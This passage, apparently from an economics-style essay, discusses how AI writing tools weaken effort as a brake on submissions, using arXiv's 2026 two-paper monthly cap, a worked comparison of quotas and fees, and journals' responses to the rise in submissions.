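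Most workers who used the tool sent its letters with little or no editing, but a given worker was still more likely to get a job offer when she spent longer on the draft.

### Limiting how often people can speak

Effort used to limit the number of messages as well. arXiv is a website where scientists post papers, often before a journal has reviewed them. Writing on its behalf in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) notes that until recently, nobody could write more than a certain number of papers a month. With AI, that limit is no longer clear. arXiv received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October 2026, it began limiting each person to two submissions a month while it works out a better policy.

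A submission quota costs authors no money, but it makes them choose, since using a slot on a weak paper means holding back a better one. Authors seem to rank their own papers fairly well, though they estimate their chances of acceptance poorly, and a quota relies only on the ranking. It won't keep out an author whose papers are all bad.

Lawford compares a quota with a fee that would bring in the same number of papers. Suppose every author has eight papers, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and submits the best two. The submitted papers average about 0.83. A fee that bothered everyone equally would raise the average to 0.875, because an author with three excellent papers could submit all of them and one with none could stay away. But suppose the fee bothers half of the authors twice as much as the rest. To bring in the same total, it has to be so high that those authors submit nothing,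 while the others submit four papers each, with an average value of 0.75. The quota then selects better papers, even though the authors excluded by the fee are no better than those who pay it.

arXiv's limit did not stop the growth. Submissions reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The total might have been higher still without the limit, and it says nothing about whether authors sent better papers. The limit is also easy to get around. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that it applies to the person who submits a paper and not to everyone who wrote it, so members of a large team can take turns. Lawford lists several journals and conferences that have introduced limits of their own, some of which count every author. One journal, *California Management Review*, found that its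 limits weren't enough and added a submission fee in September 2026.
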